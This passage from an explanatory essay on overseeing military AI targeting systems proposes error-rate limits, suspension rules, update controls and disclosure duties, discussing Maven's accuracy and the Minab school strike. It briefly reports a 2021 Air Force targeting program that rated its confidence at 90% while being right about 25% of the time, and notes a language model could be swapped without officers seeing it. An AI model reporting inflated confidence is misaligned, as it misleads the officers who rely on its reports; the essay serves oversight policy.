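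The limit of eight is based on the patrol's claim that the system flags at most 2% of evaders. If the true rate is exactly 2%, a batch of 200 has about a 5% chance of reaching the limit. If the rate has risen to 6%, the chance is about 92%. The batch has to include evaders that the system did not flag, so officers must also check a random sample of boats that turned away without causing an alert.

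One wrongful attack proves much less about the error rate. The weapon considered earlier makes 10,000 decisions a year and wrongly attacks one boat a year on average. Even if it works as promised, it has a 63% chance of at least one wrongful attack in any year. Suspending it is still sensible, because every copy may share any fault and more people could die during the investigation. If investigators find nothing new, the navy can return it to service, unless the deaths have made it unwilling to accept that rate.

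A limit on confirmed errors also gives a force a reason not to confirm them. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the US military had evidence almost immediately that the school site in Minab had been struck, but more than 120 days later the military had released no findings. Under a rule that counted only published findings, the strike would not count as an error. The limit on unknown outcomes is meant to remove that incentive. Outside evidence should also count unless the force rebuts it by a deadline. An enemy might invent victims to get a good system withdrawn, so a reviewer could require a name, a place and a date, which Airwars provided for Minab.

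Changes in conditions are worth tracking because they can give a warning before anyone dies. According to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and repeated by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Maven has probably improved since then, but such a large drop in bad weather justifies retesting a system before winter. A system's own confidence ratings cannot be relied on to show when retesting is needed, since in 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting program was right about 25% of the time while rating its confidence at 90%.

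The rule on updates has to cover parts that officers cannot see. The Pentagon can replace the language model without changing what appears on screen, and officers would then be using a different system without knowing it. Outdated data can also change a system's behaviour. A program could be set to block target recommendations until someone has checked a recent image. Officers could override the block in an emergency, and the program would record their name and reason. For a patrol, an intelligence report that links a boat to smugglers should expire too, because boats change hands.

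Withdrawing the system is practical only if the crew can work without it. They should rehearse this regularly, and someone whose results do not depend on the alerts should decide whether to withdraw it.

### Disclosure and secrecy

The military has cited the pending investigation to explain its silence about Minab. A US official also told Cohen that the findings needed further examination because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Early findings can be wrong, and publishing them can be unfair to officers who face discipline. A force also has good reason to withhold exact error rates and images that reveal what its satellites can see.

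These reasons justify removing details and taking some time, but they do not explain why the Pentagon could not say whether Maven had been involved. The military published its main findings on the *Vincennes*, Uruzgan and Kabul in the year each event happened, even though those inquiries also dealt with intelligence and secret equipment. According to Crust News, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the Minab report would stay closed until after the November elections at the earliest, a delay that the need to protect satellites does not explain.

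Secrecy can also keep lessons from the people who need them. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, though the information could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. The usual final review, in which analysts go through all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. The US official replied that the formal investigation was meant to replace it. One source suspected "damage control", but the source is anonymous and outsiders cannot check the claim.

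Outsiders can find errors that a force has missed or would rather not discuss, as journalists did after the Kabul strike. They can also test accusations made against it. In September a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab, and the State Department said it did not consider the report credible. If the evidence supports the department, publishing it would be a better answer.

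Disclosure should not depend on someone asking for it. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said of such information, "I'm not looking for detail like that." The 25 senators asked for a complete report for Congress and an unclassified version for the public, and a reviewer could make both a condition of approval. The force would also publish each year how many evaders its system had met, how many it had wrongly flagged and how many outcomes remained unknown. The letter to al-Rawi's family did not mention the circumstances of his death. After a death, the force would have a fixed time to tell the family what happened and whether software had helped select the target.
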